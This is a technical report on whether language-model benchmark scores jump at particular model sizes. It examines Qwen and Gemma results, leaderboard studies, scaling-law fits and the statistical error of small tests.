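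| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours for the added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 42.8% | 55.6% | None |
| First phase, then reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| First phase, then second phase | 65.5% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The second phase adds 23 points on AIME but only 8 on GPQA Diamond, without changing the model's size or pretraining. Qwen3.5 scores also rise most on competition mathematics between 2B and 4B, so differences in post-training could produce a similar pattern.

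For example, Qwen might have distilled the 4B model for longer than the 2B model, or from a better teacher. Or the recipe could have been the same but worked less well on the 2B model because it was too small to imitate its teacher's long solutions. Size would then have a real effect, but on how well a model learns from a teacher, and a 2B model trained another way might do much better.

Distillation can also hide a jump. A small model that learns from a strong teacher may pass a test it would have failed after ordinary training, which raises the low end of the curve. At the high end, students of the same teacher may end up with similar scores, which could partly explain why the gains after 4B are so small.

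Qwen hasn't described how it post-trained each Qwen3.5 model. It was still distilling its smaller models in late 2025, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so it probably distilled the smaller Qwen3.5 models too.

### Six Qwen3 models trained on the same amount of text

The amount of pretraining text used for each Qwen3.5 model is also unknown. If the 4B model had twice as much text as the 2B model, the HMMT slope would be 1.13 log-odds units per doubling of compute instead of 2.26. If the 2B model had more text than the 4B model, the slope would be steeper than 2.26.

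Qwen3 doesn't have this problem, because Qwen trained every model in that family on about 36 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training took about 3.7 × 10²³ operations for the 1.7B model and 8.6 × 10²³ for the 4B model.

Qwen3 has a similar jump on HMMT between 1.7B and 4B parameters, but the 4B model is a later release, so size may not explain all of it. Qwen's card gives the 1.7B model 10.2% on the February contest and 8.9% on the November one, and gives the 4B model, Qwen3-4B-2507, 57.5% and 69.6%. On GPQA Diamond, the 1.7B model scored 40.1%, the original 4B model 55.9% and Qwen3-4B-2507 65.8%. About 10 of the 26 points between the 1.7B model and Qwen3-4B-2507 therefore came with no change in size.

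The *Qwen3 Technical Report* has no HMMT scores, so we can't divide that rise in the same way. It does give AIME 2025 scores for all six dense models in the original release, with and without thinking, and MATH scores for the base models, which had no post-training. MATH is an older and easier set of competition problems.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
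| AIME 2025, with thinking | 15.1% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 67.3% | 70.4% | 72.9% |
| AIME 2025, without thinking | 2.6% | 9.8% | 19.1% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| MATH, base model | 32.4% | 43.5% | 54.1% | 60.8% | 62.0% | 61.6% |

With thinking, the AIME score rises by 29 points from 1.7B to 4B. That is 0.96 log-odds units per doubling, about the same as the invented smooth sigmoid in the first section and less than half the slope on HMMT in Qwen3.5. The slope from 0.6B to 1.7B is 0.79, so the rise to 4B continues a trend already visible in the smaller models.

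With thinking mode off, the same 1.7B and 4B models are only 9 points apart. The gap is smaller partly because both scores are closer to the floor, where a sigmoid is flatter, but the slope is also lower in log-odds, at 0.63. The larger model gains more from writing out its reasoning, so a chart of thinking-mode scores combines the effect of size with the effect of longer answers.

The base models come closest to showing the effect of training compute alone, because they were all trained on the same amount of text and were not distilled after pretraining. Their MATH scores rise by 11 points from 0.6B to 1.7B, 11 from 1.7B to 4B and 7 from 4B to 8B, with no jump. These results don't rule out a threshold on harder problems, because MATH is easier than AIME and even the smallest base model scores well above the floor.

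After 4B, the thinking-mode AIME score almost stops rising. It gains 2 points at the next doubling, while the base models' MATH score gains 7. That would be expected if distillation had brought the 4B model close to its teacher's level. But the base models' MATH score also levels off, though not until 8B, so post-training can't fully explain the flattening.

Qwen3.5 therefore has the steepest rise, but that rise is weak evidence of a threshold for competition mathematics between 2 and 4 billion parameters. The 4B model may also have trained on more text, learned from a better teacher or left fewer solutions unfinished. Qwen's newer generations can't yet show whether the jump recurs, because the smallest Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 models Qwen had listed by August 2026 have 27 billion parameters.

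Outside researchers could still remove some of the uncertainty by comparing the pre-trained 2B model, which Qwen has released, with a pre-trained 4B model. They could sample many short solutions from each or measure the probability each assigns to correct ones. (The hinted tests of Qwen3.5 used Humanity's Last Exam, not HMMT.) A similar gap between the pre-trained models would rule out post-training as the main cause, but separating the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text would still require Qwen's token counts.

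## What thousands of leaderboard models show about scale and hard tests

A family of four or five models leaves large gaps between sizes, and its developer often changes more than size from one model to the next. Several research groups have therefore studied hundreds or thousands of models together, which fills the gaps but mixes models with different designs, training texts and release dates.

Most of this work uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the same tests on every model submitted. The first version used six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. The second used harder ones: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR (reasoning in several steps), IFEval (following precise instructions) and the hardest problems in MATH (level 5). The second version had results for 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025, according to *Quantifying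 construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

### Twelve tests without a sharp transition

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities with a Comprehensive Statistical Analysis*, analysed 1,186 models from the first version of the leaderboard and 4,569 from the second. According to Berti and colleagues, none of the twelve tests showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had called emergence, not even GPQA, MuSR or level 5 of MATH. Scores changed continuously with model size, sometimes in waves. Gains became unreliable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores fell for the largest models on IFEval, MuSR and MATH.

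An earlier paper on the 1,186 models gives the method in more detail. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, first sorted the models into groups by size, design and type of training. They used analysis of variance to check whether the groups' average scores differed by more than chance would explain, and Tukey's test to find out which pairs of groups differed. They also drew maps that place models with similar scores close together. But the finding about emergence comes mainly from a regression, which in simplified form is:

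log(score) = s(log parameters) + architecture effect

Here s is a flexible curve fitted to the data. The architecture effect is a constant for each broad type of model, such as Llama or GPT-2.

This method can't detect a true break, because s is smooth by construction. If scores jumped at one size, the fitted curve would be steep there, possibly with ripples on either side. The scores are also on a logarithmic axis, which makes steep rises look gradual, as in the GPT-3 arithmetic charts. The nearly straight GSM8K curve could mean the score doubles with every doubling of size, from 1% to 2% among small models and from 40% to 80% among large ones.

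The MMLU curve doesn't fit the conclusion very well either. Sun and colleagues report that MMLU scores didn't rise until models reached about 1.3 billion parameters, although they also write that none of their curves has a flat stage.

The 1,186 models also provide less evidence about scale than you might expect from so many. A fifth have between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, so comparing them shows almost nothing about the effect of size. Only 2% have between 35 and 80 billion. About 63% are fine-tuned models, many of which share a base model and therefore a single pretraining run. The odd behaviour at large sizes may be due more to which few large models people submitted than to scale.

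### How pooling can hide a jump

There is a more basic objection. If each family has a real threshold but the thresholds are at different sizes, the average over all the families can rise smoothly. In this invented example, three families each jump from 10% to 70% in a single doubling:

| Parameters | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 10% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Family B | 10% | 10% | 70% | 70% |
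| Family C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Average | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The average gains exactly 20 points per doubling, which no individual family does.

Psychologists know this problem from experiments on learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains that when people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group's average improves gradually. *Slow or sudden* traces the same complaint about averaging animals' learning curves back to the 1930s.

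Sun and colleagues treat architecture as a random effect, but this doesn't solve the problem because their term adds only one constant per architecture. Even letting the slope differ between groups requires a further term, as Wood (2016) explains in *Random effects in package mgcv*.

The example shows why a constant isn't enough. The families average 55%, 40% and 25%, and the overall average is 40%. To remove the differences in level, we subtract 15 points from every score in family A and add 15 to every score in family C. Family A now has −5, 55, 55 and 55, and family C has 25, 25, 25 and 85. (The negative score is only a step in the calculation.) The average at each size is still 10, 30, 50 and 70, so it rises by 20 points at each step even though both families still make a single jump of 60.

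If better architectures tend to come in larger sizes, the architecture term keeps some of their advantage out of the estimated effect of size, but finding different thresholds would require a separate curve for each family. The same software can fit such curves, and *Hierarchical generalized additive models in ecology* (Pedersen, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes models in which the shape of the curve varies between groups. Sun and colleagues fitted separate curves for each type of training but not for each architecture. Even a curve for each architecture would have been too coarse, since 54% of their models are in the Llama category, and many developers besides Meta have used Llama's design.

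### Putting different families on one axis

A better approach lets model families differ from the start. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assume that all families share a few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

They collected scores on eight tests for 77 base models from 21 families and applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum gives every test a positive weight, with the most on GSM8K and MMLU, and captures nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second, which emphasises mathematics and code, and a third, which mostly reflects programming, brings the total to about 97%.

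Each of these sums is a capability measure S. For a model in family f with training compute C:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The constant θ_f is the family's efficiency, meaning how much S rises when compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and ν_f sets its level. A second formula converts the three capability measures into a score on some other task:

Accuracy = h / (1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family. The ceiling h can lie between 0.8 and 1, and in most of the fits it was 1.

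The first formula fits well in all twelve families that Ruan and colleagues plot. In each, a straight line accounts for at least 94% of the variation in the first capability measure (R² ≥ 0.94). The slopes differ a lot between families. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.52 to the measure for Llama 2 but only 0.17 for Pythia. If we extend Pythia's line, a Pythia model would need roughly ten times the compute of Llama 2 7B to match it on this measure.

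These straight lines are weaker evidence of smoothness than the R² values suggest. Llama 2 has only three sizes, and three rising points are often close to a line. The measure also combines eight tests, so a jump on one test may not be visible in the sum. The floor may also explain part of the difference in slope, because a test on which every model in a family guesses adds nothing to that family's slope.

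### What the common axis predicts about emergent tasks

Ruan and colleagues then used the second formula, fitted to weaker models, to forecast stronger models' scores on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. For word unscrambling and questions in Persian, the weaker models were those trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, or 8.4 × 10²² operations. Many of these models could already do the two arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, so for those tasks the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that amount and left GSM8K out of the capability measures.

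The table gives the typical error on the stronger models in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error.

| Task | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from capability measures |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Persian questions | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Forecasts from compute do badly partly because different model families reach different levels of ability with the same compute. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up well. Fitting the formulas doesn't always require all 47 models they used. On GSM8K, 12 well-chosen models gave much the same trends.

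The curves are smooth, but some are steep. For readability, Ruan and colleagues convert each model's capabilities into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match them. Their curve for three-digit subtraction rises from 5% to 95% over about a twelvefold increase in Llama 2 compute. The largest Llama 2 model used ten times the compute of the smallest, so a family with only those two sizes could show a large jump even though the curve is smooth.

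The result is good evidence that these four abilities aren't surprising given what else a model can do, but it is less direct evidence about compute. If everything in a family improved suddenly between two sizes, a plot against capability would still look smooth, because the values on both axes would jump together. Something like this happened with Qwen3.5, where the 2B model's HMMT score was much less surprising given its SuperGPQA score than given its size. Sudden jumps of this kind are less likely for Ruan and colleagues' models, because capability rises steadily with compute within each family, but this only covers the sizes that developers released.

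### Practice on the kind of question tested

Model families differ in efficiency partly because some were trained on more material that resembles the tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They use "training on the test task" to mean training on material similar to the test, not on leaked test questions. For example, developers may put worked instructions into the pretraining text, or choose that text by how much it improves benchmark scores. Developers started describing such practices in late 2023.

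With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from chance.

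To see what practice does to emergence, they took only the older models and tested them at several stages of the fine-tuning. They fitted the scores with the same kind of bent line that Snell and colleagues used, but against compute instead of loss:

Score = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c)

The constant c marks the compute at which scores leave the floor. On MMLU, it fell steadily as the models had more practice:

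| Practice questions | 0 | 6,400 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute where scores leave the floor | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| R² of a plain straight line | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

With no practice, the turning point is near the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, it drops to near the compute of Pythia 410M, and a straight line with no flat part describes almost all the variation. GSM8K showed a similar pattern.

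Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe this as emergence gradually disappearing. It might be more accurate to say that the threshold moves below the scale of most models they tested, since the last fit still has a turning point. Because the threshold shifts 23-fold after a brief fine-tuning, it can't be a fixed property of model size. It depends on what the model has been trained on, which is consistent with the fine-tuning results of Snell and colleagues.

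Much of the models' gain on MMLU seems to have come from skill with the question format. The usual version of the test lists four options and asks for a letter. In a "cloze" version, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. On that version, newer models had almost no advantage over older ones, and scores rose more smoothly with compute. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models were no better than older ones until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. The newer models then scored 12 and 11 points higher than the older ones.

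MMLU scores in the usual format still rose sharply under the Brier score, as Du and colleagues had found, so changing the metric didn't have the same effect as changing the format. But the format result raises a doubt about Du and colleagues' loss threshold. Their models scored 25% before the threshold, which doesn't rule out trouble with the format, because a model that nearly always picks option A also scores about 25%. The main remaining evidence against a format problem is the models' early progress on RACE.

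This study also shows that the pooling objection applies to real models. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU while Qwen 1.5 did far better, so these families rise above chance at different points. After fine-tuning, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed very similar curves. An average over families is therefore much more reliable when all the models have had the same fine-tuning, which the Open LLM Leaderboard does not ensure.

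### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

Averages can also mislead because a leaderboard contains many badly trained models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead ask how high a score developers can reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested another 2,400 open models.

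For each test, they estimate the score that 98% of models with a given compute don't exceed. Using 98% instead of the maximum keeps a few freak results from deciding the answer. The boundary has this form, where y₀, L, a and b are constants:

Boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

At 10²⁴ training operations, the score is 83% on IFEval, 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56% on MMLU-Pro, about 54% on both MuSR and level 5 of MATH, and 42% on GPQA.

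A boundary can show jumps that an average would blur. In the three-family example, the best score at each size is 10%, 70%, 70% and 70%, so the first family's jump remains visible. On the real data, more flexible curves fitted hardly any better than the S-shaped one. This is mild evidence against an abrupt step in the best attainable scores, but a weaker family's scores could still jump while staying below the boundary.

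Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the boundary changes over time. They divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. The share of new models under the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98% on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. More new models than expected beat the boundary on level 5 of MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The researchers also tested models that had never been on the leaderboard, some from as late as March 2026. Most of the exceptions were again on MATH, where the boundary had risen mainly among models with a lot of compute.

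This stability can be consistent with the 7-point gain that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU. Their dividing line, November 2023, falls inside Zhang and colleagues' first period, which runs to June 2024, so a shift in late 2023 wouldn't show up as a change between periods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measure typical models, which can improve even if the best models, which Zhang and colleagues measure, do not.

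The reason the boundary keeps rising in mathematics is less clear. Newer models may have practised more mathematics, learned from stronger teachers or written longer solutions. To test whether leaked questions had inflated scores on AIME 2025, Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the exam did better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. They found no clear evidence of this, but couldn't rule out a small effect.

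The best older and newer models should therefore score about the same on GPQA or MMLU-Pro at equal pretraining compute. On mathematics, newer models have an advantage that doesn't come from compute. A chart comparing a small model from 2024 with a large one from 2026 will exaggerate the effect of scale on mathematics, and one comparing a small new model with a large old one will understate it.

The stability also holds only when models are compared by compute. When Zhang and colleagues used parameter counts instead, the estimated boundary for a 13B model rose from 3% to 94% on level 5 of MATH between the earliest and latest dates in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of the reason is that newer models train on more text. By the 6ND rule, Qwen3 14B took about 19 times the compute of Llama 2 13B, which was trained on only 2 trillion tokens. Without token counts for Gemma 4 and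 Qwen3.5, outsiders have to compare them with older families by parameter count, and in that comparison the boundary shifts over time even on knowledge tests.

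## Telling a smooth rise from a threshold with only a few models

Pooling many models hides differences between families, so testing whether one family has a threshold requires looking at that family's three to six models alone. Those few scores can rule out some explanations, but fewer than a reader might think after seeing a line drawn through them on a chart.

### Two scores give only an average slope

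In *AstroMind*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to work out why a spacecraft had manoeuvred. Gemma 3 scored 25.8% with 4 billion parameters and 56.9% with 27 billion. Qwen3 scored 38.1% with 8 billion parameters and 67.7% with 32 billion. The researchers call the pattern consistent with a threshold, but add that two model sizes per family aren't enough to distinguish a threshold from a steep linear trend.

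More precise scores would not have shown whether Gemma's accuracy rose smoothly or jumped. Between the two models, accuracy rose by 31 points over 2.8 doublings of size, an average of 11 points per doubling. The same two scores could come from a family that gained 11 points at every doubling or from one that stayed at 25.8% up to 15B and then jumped to 56.9%.

We don't need a threshold to explain the scores either. They rise by an average of 0.49 log-odds units per doubling for Gemma 3 and 0.61 for Qwen3. Both slopes are gentler than that of the invented sigmoid in the first section, which has no threshold.

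### More unknowns than models

With more than two models, a researcher can start to test a curve's shape, but only if the curve has fewer unknowns than there are models. The table shows how many data points are left to test each curve after fitting it.

| Curve | Unknowns | Left over with 3 models | With 4 | With 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 (level, slope) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sigmoid from 0 to 100% | 2 (midpoint, slope) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
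| Sigmoid with its own ceiling | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Sigmoid with its own floor and ceiling | 4 | Too few | 0 | 2 |
| The same with a separate emergence point | 5 | Too few | Too few | 1 |

The last row is the formula from *Hinted Scaling Laws* without its hint term. It includes the plain sigmoid as a special case, so it always fits at least as well, and a better fit alone is not evidence of a threshold. With six models, only one spare data point is left to test whether the three extra unknowns are justified.

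Models that score at or near zero make this worse, because their scores constrain the curve less than higher scores would. Suppose that models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters solve 0, 0 and 1 of 30 problems, and a researcher wants to forecast the score of a 16B model. A sigmoid that passes through the 4B score gives a forecast of 9% if it rises by 0.5 log-odds units per doubling of parameters, and 93% if it rises by 3 units.

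The small models' scores can't show which curve is right. The two smallest models would both score zero 37% of the time if the gentle curve is correct and 95% of the time if the steep one is. A curve with a threshold at 3B would fit too. This is how a forecast based on two weak Qwen2.5 models predicted an AIME score of nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

### Leaving out one model at a time

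A simple way to test how much a fit depends on any one model is to remove each in turn and refit the rest. Gumaan (2026) did this in *Feedback That Backfires* for six small models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The study measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a failed tool call once the failure is in its context. The likelihood increased for all six models, but the increase tended to be smaller for larger ones.

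A straight line through the six results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. When Gumaan left out one model at a time, the crossing ranged from 20 to 79 billion, so it is not a reliable estimate of the size at which models start learning from their mistakes. Refitting the published values shows that dropping the smallest model gives the high figure and dropping the largest gives the low one.

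Gumaan gives the 37.6B figure only to argue against it. It is 22 times the size of the largest model tested, and the fitted line combines model families trained on different data. The measure, a change in log-probability, is already continuous, so using a smoother score doesn't prevent these problems.

The same check works on Gemma 4. For each of the four dense models, the table gives the score predicted by a log-odds line fitted to the other three.

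| Model left out | AIME 2026 forecast | Actual | BigBench Extra Hard forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 26% | 37.5% | 21% | 21.9% |
| E4B | 55% | 42.5% | 33% | 33.1% |
| 12B | 74% | 77.5% | 55% | 53.0% |
| 31B | 89% | 89.2% | 71% | 74.4% |

On BigBench Extra Hard, every forecast is within about 3 points of the actual score. On AIME, the forecasts for the two smallest models miss by about 12 points, in opposite directions. The AIME forecast for 31B is almost exactly right, but a line through E2B and E4B alone predicts 57% for that model. Adding the 12B model moves the forecast by 32 points.

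Misses of 12 points look like evidence against a smooth curve. Whether they are depends on how precisely a 30-problem exam measures a model.

### Sampling error on a 30-question test

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from all the similar questions that its designers could have asked. If each answer is right or wrong, a score of p on n questions has a standard error of

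√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true score of 40% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or 8.9 percentage points. About 95% of measured scores should fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, or between 22% and 58%.

| Test | Questions | Standard error at 40% | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 8.9 points | 22–58% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.5 points | 33–47% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.3 points | 37–43% |
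| BigBench Extra Hard | About 4,500 | 0.7 points | 39–41% |

The formula is only approximate for small tests, and it fails when a model scores zero. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that solves none of 30 problems, even though a model with a true score of 9.5% would solve none of them one time in twenty.

The difference between two models' scores includes the errors in both. If two models each have a true score near 40% on AIME, the standard error of the difference is 12.6 points, so their measured scores must differ by about 25 points to be clearly distinguishable. Gemma 4's 35-point rise from E4B to 12B easily passes this kind of test, but the rises of 5 and 12 points on either side of it don't.

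A claim that scores jumped is about a change in slope, which is harder to measure than a difference between two scores. On AIME, the second step in the Gemma 4 series is 30 points larger than the first. E4B's score ends the first step and starts the second, so any error in it counts twice. With one attempt per problem and independent errors, the standard error of that 30-point difference is 21 points. We can therefore be confident that the 12B model is better than E4B but unsure whether the curve bends at E4B.

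### What repeated runs can't remove

Developers often run a short test several times and average the results. Google DeepMind seems to have done so with AIME, because one of its published scores, 37.5%, equals 11.25 of the 30 problems, which isn't possible in a single run. Four attempts at each problem could give exactly the AIME scores it published for all five Gemma 4 models.

Averaging removes only part of the error. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the model's varying answers to the same question. With K attempts at each question, the variance is

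(variance between questions + average variance of answers/K)/n

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance of answers is 1/6. On 30 questions, this gives:

| Attempts per question | 1 | 4 | 16 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 9.1 points | 6.5 points | 5.6 points | 5.3 points |

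After 16 attempts, further attempts reduce the error very little. The remaining error comes from having these 30 questions and not another 30, and only new questions can reduce it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that a curve of scores during training can look very steady despite this error, because every checkpoint answers the same questions.

Noise in the answers still matters when a developer runs a test only once. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues gave 20 models 80 attempts at each problem in four 30-problem contests (*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, 2026). On HMMT 2025, a ranking based on one attempt per problem ordered roughly one pair of models in ten differently from the ranking based on all 80.

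Related questions also carry less information than unrelated ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from a collection with many variants of each template. A small mathematics model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. The larger figure is about the same as the error on a 30-question exam.

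BigBench Extra Hard has about 4,500 questions covering 23 kinds of task. The standard error of 0.7 points describes how much a score would change with new questions of the same kinds. If the test is supposed to measure reasoning in general, the effective sample size is closer to 23 than to 4,500, so the uncertainty is larger than 0.7 points.

### BIG-bench's measures of smooth and abrupt curves

A reader might hope for a formula that takes a list of scores and decides whether they jump. BIG-bench's designers proposed two, which Zhao and colleagues used to pick out their smoothest and most abrupt training runs. Both start with the models in order of size and the change in score from each to the next:

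Linearity = I/√(mean of the squared changes)

Breakthroughness = I/√(median of the squared changes)

I is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the larger of those two models has the lowest score. If the score changes by the same amount at every step, linearity and breakthroughness are equal. If most of the rise happens in one step, that step raises the mean but hardly affects the median, so linearity falls and breakthroughness grows.

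For Gemma 4's four dense models, the calculation goes as follows.

| | AIME 2026 | BigBench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in score | 5.0, 35.0, 11.7 | 11.2, 19.9, 21.4 |
| Total rise (I) | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Root of the mean square | 21.5 | 18.1 |
| Root of the median square | 11.7 | 19.9 |
| Linearity | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Breakthroughness | 4.4 | 2.6 |

With four models, linearity can't exceed 3, so BigBench Extra Hard is close to the maximum. AIME comes out as less linear and more abrupt, as it looks on a chart. But small changes to the AIME data move the figures a long way:

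| AIME data | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 31B scores 5 points lower | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| E4B scores 50.3%, as Wizwand lists | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Without the 12B model | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Lowering one score by five points raises breakthroughness by more than half. With only three changes, the median is the middle one, so the whole measure depends on the difference between two scores.

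The last row is odder. Gemma 4 launched with three dense models, which give only two changes in score. The median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so with three models the two measures are always equal, and comparing them can't show whether a curve is smooth or abrupt. Adding the 12B model, released later, partly filled the gap and nearly tripled the breakthroughness of the AIME scores.

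The formulas also use model sizes only to order the scores. A step across one doubling counts the same as a step across five, so a straight line can look abrupt if the sizes are unevenly spaced. With four models, three scores of zero in a row make the median change zero and breakthroughness infinite. These measures were useful for sorting hundreds of BIG-bench curves, but with four models it's better to report the scores themselves.

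### What each extra measurement adds

The most direct remedy is to test a model of intermediate size, which shows which half of the gap contains most of the rise. For example, Qwen3.5 scores 22.9% on HMMT at 2B and 74.0% at 4B. If the log-odds of success rose in a straight line between those sizes, a 2.8B model would score 48%. If there were a single sharp threshold, it would score about 23% or about 74%. Both are roughly 25 points from 48%, or two standard errors of a difference on a 30-problem contest, so one new model would give a fairly good test.

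The next model would help less. Halfway between 2.8B and 4B, the line gives 62%, which is only 12 to 14 points, or about one standard error, from the scores on either side. A short exam therefore limits how precisely a developer can locate a threshold, however many model sizes they train, and at some point adding questions becomes more useful than training more models.

Training more models of the same size with different random seeds shows whether a jump comes from the size or from one lucky run, since some of these models can learn a skill while others don't. If half of all runs at some size learn the skill, five runs give a 97% chance of seeing at least one success. If only a fifth do, it takes 14 runs to reach 95%. Repeating runs is expensive but possible for models of a useful size. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) uses, among other models, a set of 7B models that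 differ only in their seed. Nobody outside Google or Alibaba can repeat the training runs for Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5.

Continuous scores avoid the distortion of all-or-nothing marking, and on tests that need no written reasoning they remove the noise from sampling answers. In Miller's example, using the probability of the right answer instead of one sampled answer cuts the variance of the score by two thirds, as much as sampling unlimited answers to each question would. This probability isn't directly available for models that reason at length before answering, so researchers have to sample their answers repeatedly.

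Results for each question make comparisons between models more precise. If two models tend to fail the same questions, subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question largely cancels out the difficulty of the test. Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable when only their totals are known. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many attempts lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

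Per-problem results can also show how a score rose. Suppose a model's score goes from 20% to 60% on a 30-problem test. Its chance of success may have gone from 20% to 60% on every problem, or 12 problems may have gone from never solved to always solved. The first pattern suggests that the model became more reliable, and the second suggests that it gained a new ability that all 12 problems require. The total score is the same in both cases, and few developers publish anything else.

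Writing down a forecast before the next model is tested stops the forecaster from choosing whichever curve happens to fit the result, though it adds no data. The forecast should give the scores that a smooth curve and a threshold each predict, with a range for each. If the ranges overlap, the new model's score may not show which prediction is right.

The ranges should probably be wider than standard formulas give. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, simulated training results and found that standard 95% intervals had only 61% coverage beyond the range of the fitted data. Such intervals assume that the chosen curve is correct, and a suspected threshold puts that assumption in doubt.

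### Which small models to train

Developers who can train their own ladder of models have more choices, and several studies have examined how to spend the budget. These studies mostly forecast loss rather than test scores, so their advice only partly applies to hard benchmarks.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results for 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. They call five models "a safe bet" for fitting a scaling law, and found that one model with unusual results can spoil the fit, even when the developer adds larger models. Changing the seed can change loss by up to about 4%. Using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, that equals the effect of slightly more than doubling compute, so an unlucky run could hide the improvement from one model size to the next. Choshen and colleagues recommend varying the seed along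 with the size, instead of training every size several times.

Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be more informative than many nearby ones. When they compared two network designs, they fitted a scaling law for each to models with 4 and 34 million parameters, then checked it on a third size, 134 million. They also show why extrapolation is risky. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes gave similar predictions near the data but widely different estimates of the loss that no amount of scaling could remove.

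Lourie and colleagues' advice suits a developer who already trusts the shape of the curve. In a straight-line fit to three evenly spaced sizes, the middle model has no effect on the slope, so they can tolerate larger errors near the centre. Someone looking for a threshold needs an accurate middle score, because the bend in the curve depends on it more than on either of the others. They also need more closely spaced sizes, because they could miss a threshold that falls in a large gap.

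*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which training run to do next. It keeps several fits that are plausible given the results so far, then picks the run that should most reduce uncertainty about the target, taking into account how much of the budget the run would use. Runs for which the fits give different predictions are especially useful. Across eight kinds of scaling problem, the method often came close to the accuracy of fitting every available run, with about 10% of the budget. For a jump, the same reasoning favours training a model in the middle of the gap, where the predictions of a step and a steep S-curve differ most.

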